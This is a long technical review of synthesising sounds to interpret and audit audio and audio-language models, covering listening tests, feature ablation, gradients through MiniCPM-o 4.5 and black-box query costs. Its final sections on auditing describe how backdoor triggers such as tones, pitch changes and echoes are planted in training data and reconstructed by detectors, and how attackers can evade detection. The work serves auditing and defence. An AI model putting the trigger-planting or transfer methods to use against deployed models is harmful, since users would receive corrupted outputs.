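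Few developers would go to such trouble, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the scenario may rarely be plausible. Their more important finding is that unaltered networks process synthesised images largely along different paths from photographs. They found this by comparing how images of the same class, images of different classes and synthesised images activate each layer. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They also prove that it can only be guaranteed to be reliable when a lot is already known about the network.

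The same check is easy to run on sound. For a unit that responds to coughs, a researcher would compare activations in every earlier layer for three pairs of sounds: two recorded coughs, a cough and an unrelated sound, and a cough and the synthesised clip. If the clip's activations are no more similar to a cough's than the unrelated sound's are, the clip activates the unit through different processing in the earlier layers. The clip may still be useful as a warning that the unit can be activated this way, but it is a poor guide to how the network processes a real cough.

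### A listening test for sound

A brief search found no equivalent of these experiments for sound, though a longer one might. Das and Hitzler leave testing with people to future work. The results on images may not carry over, because people find it harder to compare sounds that they hear one after another, and synthesised sounds may be noisier than the images in these studies. A version for listeners could work as follows:

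1. Choose units at random from several layers, so that nobody can select the ones with the best sounds.
2. For each unit, prepare recorded examples and synthesised ones, all at the same loudness. Include some that activate the unit weakly.
3. Let each listener hear only one kind of example. A further group hears none.
4. Play two new recordings and ask which one activates the unit more.

A unit's score would be the percentage of listeners who choose correctly, the measure that *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses for images. With nine strong and nine weak examples of two seconds each, plus the two new recordings, one question would take about 40 seconds, and 18 questions would take 12 minutes without replays. But few people can remember 18 unfamiliar sounds, so three or four examples of each kind would probably be better.

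The number of answers needed depends on the difference that the researcher wants to detect. For two groups with true scores p and q, a standard approximation for the number of answers per group is

n ≈ 7.84 · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 175 answers to distinguish 82% from 92%, and about 740 to distinguish 67% from 60%. Answers from the same listener or about the same unit are related, so a real experiment would need more.

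The choice of new recordings matters as much as the number of listeners. If one recording in a pair contains speech and the other an engine, people can answer correctly after hearing almost any example from a speech unit, so both should come from the same broad category. Some pairs should also separate sounds that normally occur together. For the "train" neurons, one recording could contain wind without a train and the other a train without wind. Someone who had heard ordinary recordings of trains would have little basis for choosing the wind. If the neuron detects wind and the optimiser has produced wind alone, listeners in the synthesised group should choose correctly. Synthesised sounds have the best chance of being useful in cases like this, which random pairs would seldom test.

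Pairs like these would also show whether a generative model has added misleading content. Suppose a unit responds to hiss and the generative model adds a voice to it. Listeners asked to choose between hiss and a voice may then choose the voice, and their score would fall below 50%. Comparing them with a group that hears examples made without the generative model would show whether the clearer sound helps listeners more than the added content misleads them.

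A second experiment could adapt the covered photographs of Zimmermann and colleagues. The researcher would take a recording that strongly activates a unit, make two versions with a different short stretch silenced in each, and ask listeners which version activates the unit more. Cutting abruptly to silence creates a click that could itself activate the unit, so the edges need short fades. The researcher should also repeat the measurement with quiet noise instead of silence. The listeners' choices could then be compared with those of a simple program that always picks the version with more sound energy. If listeners do no better than this program, the examples haven't taught them much about the unit.

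### Disabling and amplifying units

The listening test measures whether people can tell what activates a unit. It doesn't show whether the unit affects what the model does, because later layers may not use its output. To find out, the researcher can set the unit's activation to zero or raise it, then measure how the model's output changes.

Kawamura and colleagues disabled 22 neurons that were active for both angry and happy speech. A classifier trained on the model's output then recognised both emotions less accurately, while its accuracy on other emotions changed little. Disabling 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. They also report that disabling 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved recognition of two other genres, country and pop. They suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons and had misclassified some country and pop songs.

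The comparison with random neurons is useful but probably not quite fair. The method tends to select neurons that are often active, and setting a neuron to zero has no effect on a clip for which it is already zero. It would be better to choose the random neurons from those that are active about as often as the selected ones.

These experiments also can't show what the neurons respond to. Angry and happy speech are both usually loud and lively, so neurons that detect loudness could explain the same loss of accuracy. A researcher could test this by making calm speech louder and checking whether the neurons become active. To show that the model recognises anger from particular neurons, a researcher would need both to edit sounds to find what activates those neurons and to disable them to find whether the model uses them.

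A unit's description may be right even if disabling the unit has no effect, because other units may carry the same information, as the thousand or more features for the vowel "A" suggest. Researchers studying larger models therefore tend to disable groups of units. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests whether disabling the neurons for one emotion affects that emotion or others, and also amplifies those neurons to steer the model.

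Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's features to stop it from detecting speech where there was none. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and they counted a false detection whenever this estimate was below 0.5 for a clip without speech. They picked the 100 features that best predicted these errors and amplified or weakened each one to make the errors less likely. Averaged over three datasets, the false detection rate fell from 37% to 11%. The share of wrong words on clean speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

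With a shift three times as large, false detections almost disappeared, but Whisper got 98.4% of words wrong. Testing only that larger shift would have suggested that the features are essential for recognising words, when it may only have pushed the model far outside its normal range. Anyone who amplifies a unit should therefore try several strengths, starting with activations that occur for real recordings. The experiment also shifted the 100 features together, so its result doesn't confirm the description of any one of them.

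### Comparison with an untrained network

Synthesised sounds can be convincing even when the network is untrained. Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss (2018), in *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures*, synthesised sounds such as wind chimes and tapping by matching correlations between channels, much as Chorowski and colleagues did for speech. They got their best results with six single-layer networks whose weights were random and untrained. Each network had 512 filters, which covered between 2 and 64 time steps of a spectrogram. A network trained on about a million labelled clips gave no better textures. A version of the paper was published in 2019 as *Audio Texture Synthesis with Random Neural Networks*.

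The quality score measures how much the labels from a separate, trained classifier changed between the original and the synthesised sound, so lower is better. For rhythmic sounds, matching the correlations gave 9.9. Converting the originals to spectrograms and back gave 9.7, so the synthesis added almost no error by this measure. The method did less well on sounds with a definite pitch (16.8 compared with 12.6), and matching the correlations alone often failed to reproduce a rhythm people would hear. No scores from listeners are given.

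The realism came from the recording, because the correlations contain a great deal of detail about the original clip and the random filters only have to preserve it. A table of correlations between 512 channels contains 131,328 different numbers, so six networks give about 788,000, while one second of the spectrogram has only about 64,000 values. Without a penalty to prevent it, the optimiser often reproduced the original almost exactly, shifted by a few seconds. *Texture synthesis using shallow convolutional networks with random filters* reports a similar result for pictures, with untrained networks sometimes matching or surpassing the best texture models of the time.

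Activation maximisation from noise has no recording to copy, so an untrained network is unlikely to give such realistic results. The risk is greater when the search uses real sound in some other way, for example by starting from a clip or using a generative model, because a listener may then hear speech or music that would have been there whatever the network had learned.

Comparing the clips with ones from random-weight copies of the model can reveal this. Several copies are better than one, because each random unit responds to something different.

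A clip can pass this comparison without showing what its particular unit responds to, because every unit in a speech model might produce speech-like sounds that random networks don't. The listening test therefore needs another group, which hears clips synthesised for a different unit in the same trained model. If that group predicts the first unit's activations as well as the group with the correct clips, people are using a general impression of the model rather than anything specific to the unit.

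Recorded examples also need to be compared with those from an untrained network. In any collection, an untrained unit will also have 20 clips that activate it most, and those clips will have something in common, perhaps loudness or a strong hiss. Kawamura and colleagues compared two trained networks but no untrained one, so some of the overlap they found between datasets could come from the network's design. They found neurons that respond to particular octaves under both kinds of training, and an untrained network might have some too, because its input already separates high frequencies from low ones.

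## Carrying the gradient through a model that takes in sound and text

Most of the networks described so far take in only sound. An audio-language model also takes in a text prompt and generates a reply, so the optimiser can target a unit in the audio encoder, the reply, or something in between. Different targets show different things about the model, and the prompt affects only some of these targets.

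### From waveform to reply

Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, describe an open-weight model with 9.34 billion parameters that follows the usual design. It also takes in pictures and can answer in speech, but a search for sounds that affect its text replies needs only these parts:

| Stage | Design | Numbers for a 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 samples a second | 160,000 |
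| Front end | Log-mel spectrogram with 80 bands | 1,000 × 80 |
| Audio encoder | Whisper medium's encoder, 24 layers, 307 million parameters | 500 × 1,024 |
| Projector | Two layers, 21 million parameters | 100 × 4,096 |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers, 8.19 billion parameters | 100 × 4,096 per layer, plus the text |
| Output | A score for every token in the vocabulary | 151,748 per position |

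The projector turns every five encoder vectors into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) describes a similar two-layer projector that supplies between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors a second. In the model described in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026), special tokens mark where in the text the projected vectors go. The language model then processes sound and text together.

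Cui and colleagues connected the learned parts so gradients can pass through all of them. The front end isn't learned, so a researcher still needs a differentiable version of it.

Low numerical precision can also stop the search. The model uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a sample of 0.6 would change nothing. The researcher should store the waveform in 32-bit numbers and convert only what enters the network.

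According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 12B has no audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into pieces of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and projects each piece directly into the language model's vector space. A gradient can therefore reach the samples without passing through a mel spectrogram. But the search might add a buzz that repeats with each piece, 25 times a second, as with the stride of wav2vec 2.0.

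### Four places for the target

| Target | Question it answers | Effect of the prompt | Layers the gradient crosses in MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the audio encoder | Which sounds does the encoder detect? | None | Up to 24 |
| Projected vector | Which sounds reach the language model in this form? | None | 24, plus the projector |
| Feature in the language model | Which sounds activate it in this context? | Depends on the layer and on the order of sound and text | 24, the projector and up to 36 more |
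| Log-probability of a reply | Which sounds lead to this reply to this prompt? | Strong | All 60, the projector and the output layer |

An encoder target shows what information is available to the language model, but not whether the language model uses it. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a speaker's gender from layer 25 of the Whisper large-v3 encoder, and it was right 94.6% of the time. When they asked Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with the same encoder, for the speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time. The classifier had learned from 2,000 labelled examples, while Qwen2-Audio was only asked a question, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method. The sparse autoencoder features that Aparin and colleagues found in Whisper are also encoder targets.

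Single coordinates of the projected vector are probably poor targets, for the same reason as in the residual stream. A more useful target is the cosine similarity between the projected vector and the language model's word vector for, say, "siren". A high value would show that the projector places some sound close to the word, but a low value would show little, because the language model may recognise sirens from vectors that resemble no word. The 4,096 numbers between the projector's two layers are another option, since each passes through a ReLU separately and so is more likely to have its own meaning.

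Features inside the language model are more closely connected to its behaviour. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on layers 5, 16 and 26 of Qwen2-Audio and named the features from recorded clips. For 50 randomly chosen concepts, experts rated how well the names fitted the clips at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on the original activations. These ratings probably overstate how clear a typical feature is, because the researchers first selected the 5,000 most consistent ones. Setting features related to happiness to a chosen value changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "happy" for 75% of samples. The researchers did not synthesise any sounds.

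They ranked clips by a feature's average activation multiplied by the share of time steps at which it was active, because a single audio token is often too short to contain a whole sound. An optimiser can't use that product directly because the share is based on a count, which has no gradient. Maximising the average alone would favour long sounds less strongly than the product does.

### When the prompt matters

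The language model's attention is causal, so the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. A prompt can therefore change the vectors at the audio positions only if it comes before the sound. To avoid this, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, gave Gemma 4 12B no text when they tested which properties of speech a simple classifier could predict from each layer. Pitch was easiest to predict from layer 4 and the identity of speech sounds from layer 11. The F1 score for speech sounds (1 when every prediction is right) fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.08 at layer 48. A search for a feature that detects a particular vowel should therefore probably start near layer 11, although the model doesn't necessarily use every property that a classifier can predict.

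Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, measured the prompt's influence on the audio vectors. They passed 1,000 utterances through Gemma 4 12B, first with an unrelated text and then with instructions to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion. The similarity between the vectors produced with the unrelated text and those produced with the instructions stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 and then fell gradually. In Inkling-Small, another model without an encoder, it stayed very high until the last of 42 layers.

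Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is unaffected by any shift that all the vectors share. If the emotion instruction added the same vector at every audio position, the similarity would stay at 1 even if the shift strongly activated an emotion feature. The researcher should therefore measure the chosen feature under several prompts, even in an early layer. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the prompt may start to matter at an earlier layer of the language model, because a separate encoder has already done much of the audio processing.

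### The log-probability of a reply

For a sound x, a prompt q and a reply y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the target is

log p(y | x, q) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The program supplies the whole reply along with the input, so a single forward pass gives every term, and the program never has to differentiate through the choice of a word. Using the logarithm avoids the flat slopes that stalled the search on the singing detector. If a reply token has a probability of one in a million, the slope of that probability with respect to the token's score is about one millionth, while the slope of its logarithm is almost 1.

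This target depends most on the prompt. If the prompt is "Is someone speaking?", the reply "yes" may have a probability of 60% even when the clip is silent. The search can then raise the log-probability by at most −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and a researcher would learn little from the clip about what the model recognises as speech. The researcher should first measure the reply's probability for silence and for ordinary recordings. Averaging the target over several wordings of the question also makes it harder for the search to exploit any one wording.

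Even when the search succeeds, the reply doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. A clip that produces the reply "dog" could contain a bark, the spoken word "dog", or a spoken request to answer "dog". Noise might also produce this reply, by activating the encoder's bark units or by affecting only the later layers. Comparing the clip's encoder activations with those for real barks would help distinguish these cases.

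### Discrete audio tokens

MiniCPM-o 4.5 passes continuous vectors to its language model, and so do the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which have an encoder. Other systems first round each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, mention the audio generators MusicGen and AudioLM, which work with such entries. If e is the encoder's vector and the codebook contains c₁, c₂ and so on, the language model receives

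q = the c_j with the smallest ‖e − c_j‖

Suppose the codebook contains only the numbers 0 and 1. An e of 0.3 becomes 0, and so does an e of 0.31. A small change to the sound has no effect, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined.

The usual solution is the straight-through approximation. The program computes

q̃ = e + constant(q − e)

where constant(·) means that backpropagation treats the bracket as a fixed number. In the forward pass, q̃ equals q. In the backward pass, the gradient for q goes to e unchanged, as if no rounding had taken place.

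Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, point out that every e that rounds to the same entry then gets the same gradient. A better estimate of the gradient at e itself is

∇a(e) ≈ ∇a(q) + H · (e − q)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of a at q. The approximation leaves out the last term, so its error grows with the distance to the codebook entry and with the curvature of the target, as *NSVQ* (2026) also concludes. Suppose the target is a = −(q − 0.6)². For e = 0.3, the approximation gives the slope at 0, which is 1.2, although the slope at 0.3 is only 0.6.

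With a step size of 0.1, the search moves e from 0.3 to 0.42 and then to 0.54, which rounds to 1. The slope at 0.54 is −0.8, so the next step takes e back to 0.46, which rounds to 0. The search keeps crossing 0.5 and may stop on the worse side, so the program should save the best sound it has found, not the last one.

*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) explains that the commitment loss, a penalty used during training, keeps the approximation accurate by pulling encoder vectors and codebook entries together. This should work for sounds like the training recordings, but an optimised sound may produce vectors far from any entry. Adding λ‖e − q‖² to the search as a penalty should help.

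Another solution is to approximate the rounding, one of the two approaches that *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) distinguishes. The program can replace the nearest entry with a weighted average in which closer entries count more. Gradients then pass through normally, but the language model receives blends it was not trained on. The finished sound has to go through the original rounding, which may lower the activation.

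The researcher can also give up on the waveform and search over the tokens. Researchers who study text models have to do this, because words are discrete. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for prompts that activate a chosen neuron or direction while remaining fluent. They extended Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses gradients to choose promising token swaps and then tests them. The estimated gain from replacing entry c with c′ is

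(c′ − c) · ∂a/∂c

A 10-second clip at 25 tokens a second, with a codebook of 1,024 entries, has 250 × 1,023 ≈ 256,000 possible swaps, and one backward pass ranks them all. The ranking can be badly wrong because a swap is a large jump. In the example with two entries, the estimated gain from replacing 0 with 1 is 1.2, but the true gain is 0.2. Testing swaps one at a time can also miss improvements that need two changes at once.

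A decoder still has to turn the resulting tokens into sound, and the encoder may convert that sound back into different tokens. The listener would then hear something other than what activated the model, so the researcher should encode the decoded sound again and measure the activation it produces.

### Similarity to a sentence

With a contrastive sound-text model such as CLAP, the researcher can use a written description as the target. CLAP has an encoder f for sounds and an encoder g for texts, and the optimiser maximises the cosine similarity

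s(x, t) = cos( f(x), g(t) )

for a fixed sentence t. The gradient passes only through the sound encoder. The result shows which sounds CLAP associates with the sentence, and reveals nothing about another model such as MiniCPM-o 4.5.

Contrastive training uses batches of matching pairs and rewards the model for telling each sound's own text from the others in the batch:

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ]

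Suppose a batch has 64 pairs, the temperature τ is 0.05, and a barking clip has a similarity of 0.5 to its own text and 0.1 to each of the others. The model then assigns the right text a probability of 98%, so raising the similarity further would barely reduce the training loss. An optimiser may push it to 0.9, a range in which training did little to determine what the score means. Many details of a sentence may also have little effect on the score. If no other text in the batch mentions a dog, any bark is enough for the model to identify "a small dog barks twice in the distance" as the right text.

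A sound can therefore score high even if nobody hears what the sentence describes. Listeners often misidentified even the synthesiser sounds that Cherep and colleagues found by maximising CLAP's score. Faisal and colleagues report that CLAP's scores and their experts both favoured the names from their method, but those scores compared two texts, neither of which had been optimised against CLAP. They had also used CLAP to select the features. A brief search found no study that compared CLAP's scores for optimised sounds with what people hear. A fair test would have listeners describe the clip without seeing the sentence.

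### Memory and time for one clip

The following estimate for MiniCPM-o 4.5 is calculated from the published dimensions, not measured. It assumes a 10-second clip without padding and 50 tokens for the prompt and reply, which gives the language model 150 positions. Each weight takes two bytes, and each position needs two operations per weight in the forward pass. The backward pass needs about as many operations as the forward pass, because the weights stay fixed. The estimate also assumes that the graphics processor sustains 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of the rated speed of an Nvidia A100.

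| | Unit in the encoder's last layer | Log-probability of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.6 GB | 17.0 GB |
| Activations stored for the backward pass | 0.6 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Operations per step | 0.6 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| Time for 1,000 steps | 6 seconds | 56 seconds |

For the reply, the forward pass takes 2 × 307 million × 500 operations in the encoder and 2 × 8.19 billion × 150 in the language model, plus a few in the projector. The total is 2.8 trillion operations, and the backward pass doubles that total. The memory estimate assumes about 16,000 stored numbers per position in each encoder layer and 64,000 in each language model layer, plus the attention weights and output scores. The waveform and the optimiser's records of it take less than 2 MB.

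A search for a reply should therefore fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Cui and colleagues report that the model runs in less than 12 GB, but this must refer to compressed weights, since 9.34 billion weights at two bytes each take 18.7 GB. Software for running compressed models often can't compute gradients. The times are optimistic, especially for the encoder, where fixed overheads would be a larger share of the total. The 24,000 steps that Feather and colleagues used would take at least 22 minutes per clip.

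### Without access to the weights

Someone who can only send sounds to a model and receive its replies can't measure its units, projected vectors or features, so they can target only the reply. *ContextBench* (2025) notes the same limit for text, where methods without gradients can't directly activate a chosen part of the model.

If the service returns log-probabilities, the researcher can estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time:

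∂a/∂xₙ ≈ ( a(x + δuₙ) − a(x) ) / δ

Here uₙ is 1 at sample n and 0 elsewhere, and δ is a small number. A 10-second clip has 160,000 samples, so one gradient takes 160,001 queries. At one query a second, a single step of gradient ascent would take 44 hours. Backpropagation provides the same information with about as much computation as two forward passes. Random directions are no faster, because each one captures on average only 1/160,000 of the gradient's squared length.

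Adjusting fewer numbers helps much more. With a generator controlled by a code of 128 numbers, estimating the gradient takes 129 queries. A synthesiser needs even fewer, but both the generator and the synthesiser limit which sounds the search can find.

Many services return only text, and most small changes to the sound don't change the reply, so the researcher has no gradient to follow, as with a codebook. They can estimate the probability of a reply by sending the same sound repeatedly, but if that probability is near 50%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 2,500 replies. If the reply never appears, they can't tell which changes to the sound make it more likely.

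Running the search on a public model and playing the result to the closed one is often more practical. This works best when the two share an encoder. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of Whisper large-v3, so a sound optimised for a unit in one should activate the same unit in the other. If the developer has trained the encoder further, or uses a different one, the sound may not transfer. Most of the commands that Soomro and colleagues synthesised without a decoder did not transfer.

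## Using synthesised sounds to audit multimodal models

An audit is a systematic search for behaviour that a model's developer or users would not accept. Auditors usually test a model on collected recordings, which can reveal a fault only if they contain the sound that causes it. An optimiser can synthesise sounds that nobody thought to collect, so it might find faults that ordinary tests miss. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks that recognise spoken commands, so how well the method would work on a large audio-language model can only be inferred.

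### What an auditor would look for

The clearest case is a planted trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan. An attacker adds a chosen sound to a small part of the training data and pairs those recordings with a wrong label or reply. The trained model then behaves normally unless its input contains that sound. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers that researchers have tried on speech models, including a steady tone, raised pitch, a changed rhythm, an emotional voice and the echo of a particular room.

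An optimiser can look for a tone by adding sound to recordings. An echo changes the whole recording, so the optimiser would have to adjust the echo itself:

y(n) = Σₘ r(m) · x(n − m)

Here x is a recording, y is the same recording with the echo, and r is the room's response to a single click. If r lasts half a second at 16,000 samples a second, it has 8,000 numbers to adjust. The auditor would apply the same r to many recordings and search for values of r that change the model's behaviour on most of them. Changes of pitch or rhythm need other formulas, so the auditor has to guess the kind of trigger before starting the search.

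The activations of many features in Jasper seem to depend on the speaker's gender, so an auditor may also want to know whether a model's output depends on gender or accent. Because the auditor already knows what to vary, comparing the outputs for the same sentences read by many speakers is a more direct first test than synthesising sounds. If the outputs differ, synthesising sounds could help to explain why, for example by showing whether a low pitch has the same effect without any words.

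The method is better suited to finding non-speech sounds that a model transcribes as text, such as those that trigger Whisper's false speech detections, because nobody can test every possible noise. The search could maximise the probability of a transcript and penalise any sound in which a second recogniser detects words.

A model that takes in sound and text may also use one feature for a written word, the spoken word and the sound of the thing it names. Suppose a model becomes more cautious when the word "gun" appears in a prompt. An auditor could find the direction in activation space that separates sentences with the word from similar sentences without it, then synthesise a sound that maximises the activation along that direction. If the result resembles a slamming door, and recordings of slamming doors also make the model more cautious, the model is probably confusing them with gunshots.

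### The procedure

Suppose a company uses an audio-language model to label phone calls as "angry" or "calm", and an auditor wants to know whether anything other than anger affects the label. The audit could go as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and express it as a number b, here the log-probability of "angry" minus that of "calm".
2. Find the features that influence b.
3. Synthesise several sounds for each of these features, with different starting points and priors.
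4. Listen to the sounds and write down a hypothesis about what they have in common.
5. Test the hypothesis on new recordings.
6. Disable the feature and measure how much the effect shrinks.

In step 2, disabling 10,000 features one at a time would take 10,000 forward passes per recording. A single backward pass gives an estimate for all of them:

change in b when feature j is disabled ≈ −f_j · ∂b/∂f_j

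where f_j is the strength of feature j. If the strength is 2 and the slope is 0.3, disabling the feature should lower b by about 0.6. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant, so the auditor should actually disable the most promising features before synthesising anything.

For properties such as gender and accent, Aparin and colleagues ranked sparse autoencoder features by their Fisher score. For two groups of speakers, A and B, a common form is

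F_j = (μ_A − μ_B)² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation in each group. They then kept only the highest-ranked features, or removed only those, and measured how well a classifier could still tell the groups apart. The model's label may not depend on a high-ranked feature, so an auditor would look for features with both a high Fisher score and a large effect on b. The auditor would also have to repeat this for each model, since the features that Aparin and colleagues found in HuBERT did not match those in Whisper.

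Suppose the sounds for one feature all contain crackling, like a bad phone line. The auditor should form a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that adding crackling at a stated loudness makes the model label more calls as angry. The auditor then runs 200 new calls through the model with and without crackling. Adding it changes the label from "calm" to "angry" for 30 calls and from "angry" to "calm" for eight. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tries. Repeating the test with a different noise at the same loudness would show whether the crackling itself matters.

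The crackling increased the number of calls labelled "angry" by 22 out of 200, or 11 percentage points. If the increase is only 3 points with the feature disabled, the feature probably accounts for about 8/11, or 73%, of the effect. Disabling other features that are active about as often should make much less difference. If disabling the crackling feature reduces the effect only slightly, that would not by itself disprove the hypothesis about crackling.

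### Planted triggers as a benchmark

Such a procedure is hard to judge on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which faults it should find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 known triggers in an image classifier. For example, they trained it to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

| Kind of trigger | Share of training images altered, per trigger | How often the trigger worked | Did any tool help people find it? |
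|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% | Yes |
| Style applied to the whole image | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% | No |
| Object already in the photograph | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% | Yes |

Nine synthesis tools each made images for every trigger. For each tool, a separate group of 100 people saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. Another group saw the images from all nine tools and did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

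Feature visualisation with Fourier coefficients, which the 2021 experiment on wav2vec 2.0 adapted to sound, showed no convincing sign of success. Casper and colleagues also tried something close to steps 2 and 3 of the procedure above. They doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer, picked the ten units that most increased the score of the attacker's chosen class, and synthesised images for those units. This helped people less than synthesising images for the class score. They think the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that images for single units also show a lot of irrelevant content. An auditor should therefore synthesise some sounds directly for the behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features might work better than single units because they are meant to separate such patterns, but this experiment didn't test them.

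These scores are low, but synthesis still did well compared with the alternative that Casper and colleagues tried, a set of 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an existing image. Although these tools were given images that already contained the trigger, most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. But the benchmark is easier than a real audit in some ways, because planted triggers tend to create very strong associations and the participants had a list of options that included the right answer.

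*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes a follow-up in which one team beat the 49% record. The competition also included four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, and two of the five entries identified all four. One of these trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the wrong label but did not resemble the attacker's chosen class. The other measured how sensitive the class score was to a long list of named concepts, without synthesising any images, and picked out those to which the altered network was sensitive but an unaltered one was not.

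Another team reported that maximising the class score tended to hide the trigger behind stronger natural features. The same would probably happen with sound, because the clip that most increases the score for "angry" is likely to contain shouting. If the auditor has a clean reference model, such as the public model that the company fine-tuned, the search can maximise the difference instead:

log p_suspect(y | x, q) − log p_reference(y | x, q)

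where y is the reply, x the sound and q the prompt. Suppose shouting gives "angry" a probability of 95% in the suspect model and 94% in the reference. The difference is 0.01. A trigger tone that gives 90% and 2% has a difference of 3.8, so the search prefers the tone. It can't find a trigger that the reference model also contains, and it may return noise on which the two models happen to disagree.

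No method in either study reliably revealed the style triggers. Like style triggers, echo and pitch triggers change the whole recording, and Wang and colleagues describe two of them as imperceptible. An audit based on synthesised sounds would therefore probably miss them more often than it would miss an added tone.

### Reconstructing triggers in speech models

Security researchers also synthesise triggers to find out whether a model contains one. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the first method of this kind was Neural Cleanse. For each class c, it looks for the smallest change v that makes inputs from the other classes come out as c. In simplified form, it minimises

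average over x of error(x + v, c) + λ · ‖v‖₁

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v. A planted trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so the change for that class should be unusually small. To decide what counts as unusual, the method computes

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose a recogniser of ten commands needs changes of size 12, 40, 42, 43, 45, 46, 48, 49, 51 and 52. The median is 45.5 and the MAD is 3.5. The first command has an index of 6.5, while no other exceeds 1.3.

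An index above 2 doesn't establish that a model is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it that way. If the sizes in clean models follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes will fall that far below the median by chance. About 21% of clean models with ten classes would then have at least one such class, as would about 55% of those with 35 classes.

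Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried Neural Cleanse on networks that recognise ten spoken commands. They trained 256 clean networks and, for each of two attacks, 256 networks with triggers. In one attack, a burst of noise replaced between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds of the recording. In the other, noise made up 5 to 20% of the mix throughout the recording. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trigger gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one.

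| Method | Burst of noise | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Method of Xu and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Their more robust version, against an attacker who knows the method | 88.9% | 90.5% |

For their own method, Xu and colleagues trained another 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 with triggers. They then jointly optimised ten inputs and a classifier that was given each network's outputs for those inputs. The inputs are synthesised sounds, but nobody has to understand them. An attacker who knew the details could evade the basic version, so they added a more robust one, which uses random settings the attacker can't know.

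This is good evidence that optimised sounds can reveal tampering in a small speech model. But the AUC doesn't measure whether a reconstructed sound resembled the real trigger, which an auditor needs to know to warn people about a particular sound. Training thousands of copies also isn't practical for a model with billions of weights.

Neural Cleanse has a different problem with large models. It needs a separate search for each possible output. We estimated earlier that one search on MiniCPM-o 4.5 would take 56 seconds, so covering every token in its vocabulary would take about 98 days. Most replies contain several tokens, so covering every possible reply would take even longer. The auditor would have to start from a short list of replies that could do harm.

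*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two ways Neural Cleanse can mislead. It can get stuck in a local minimum and miss a real trigger, or it can find an almost perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody tampered with. In one case, the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Similarly, the smallest change that makes a command recogniser classify every recording as "yes" might be the addition of a quiet "yes".

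*MM-BD* (2022) avoids assumptions about the form of the trigger. For each class, it uses gradient ascent to find the largest possible lead over the other classes:

r_c = max over x of [ z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x) ]

This is close to the class target of feature visualisation, but the method uses only r_c, not the synthesised input. It flags a model if the largest r_c is an outlier. For sound, this would avoid the difficulty of interpreting noisy clips, but auditors would not know which sound to warn people about.

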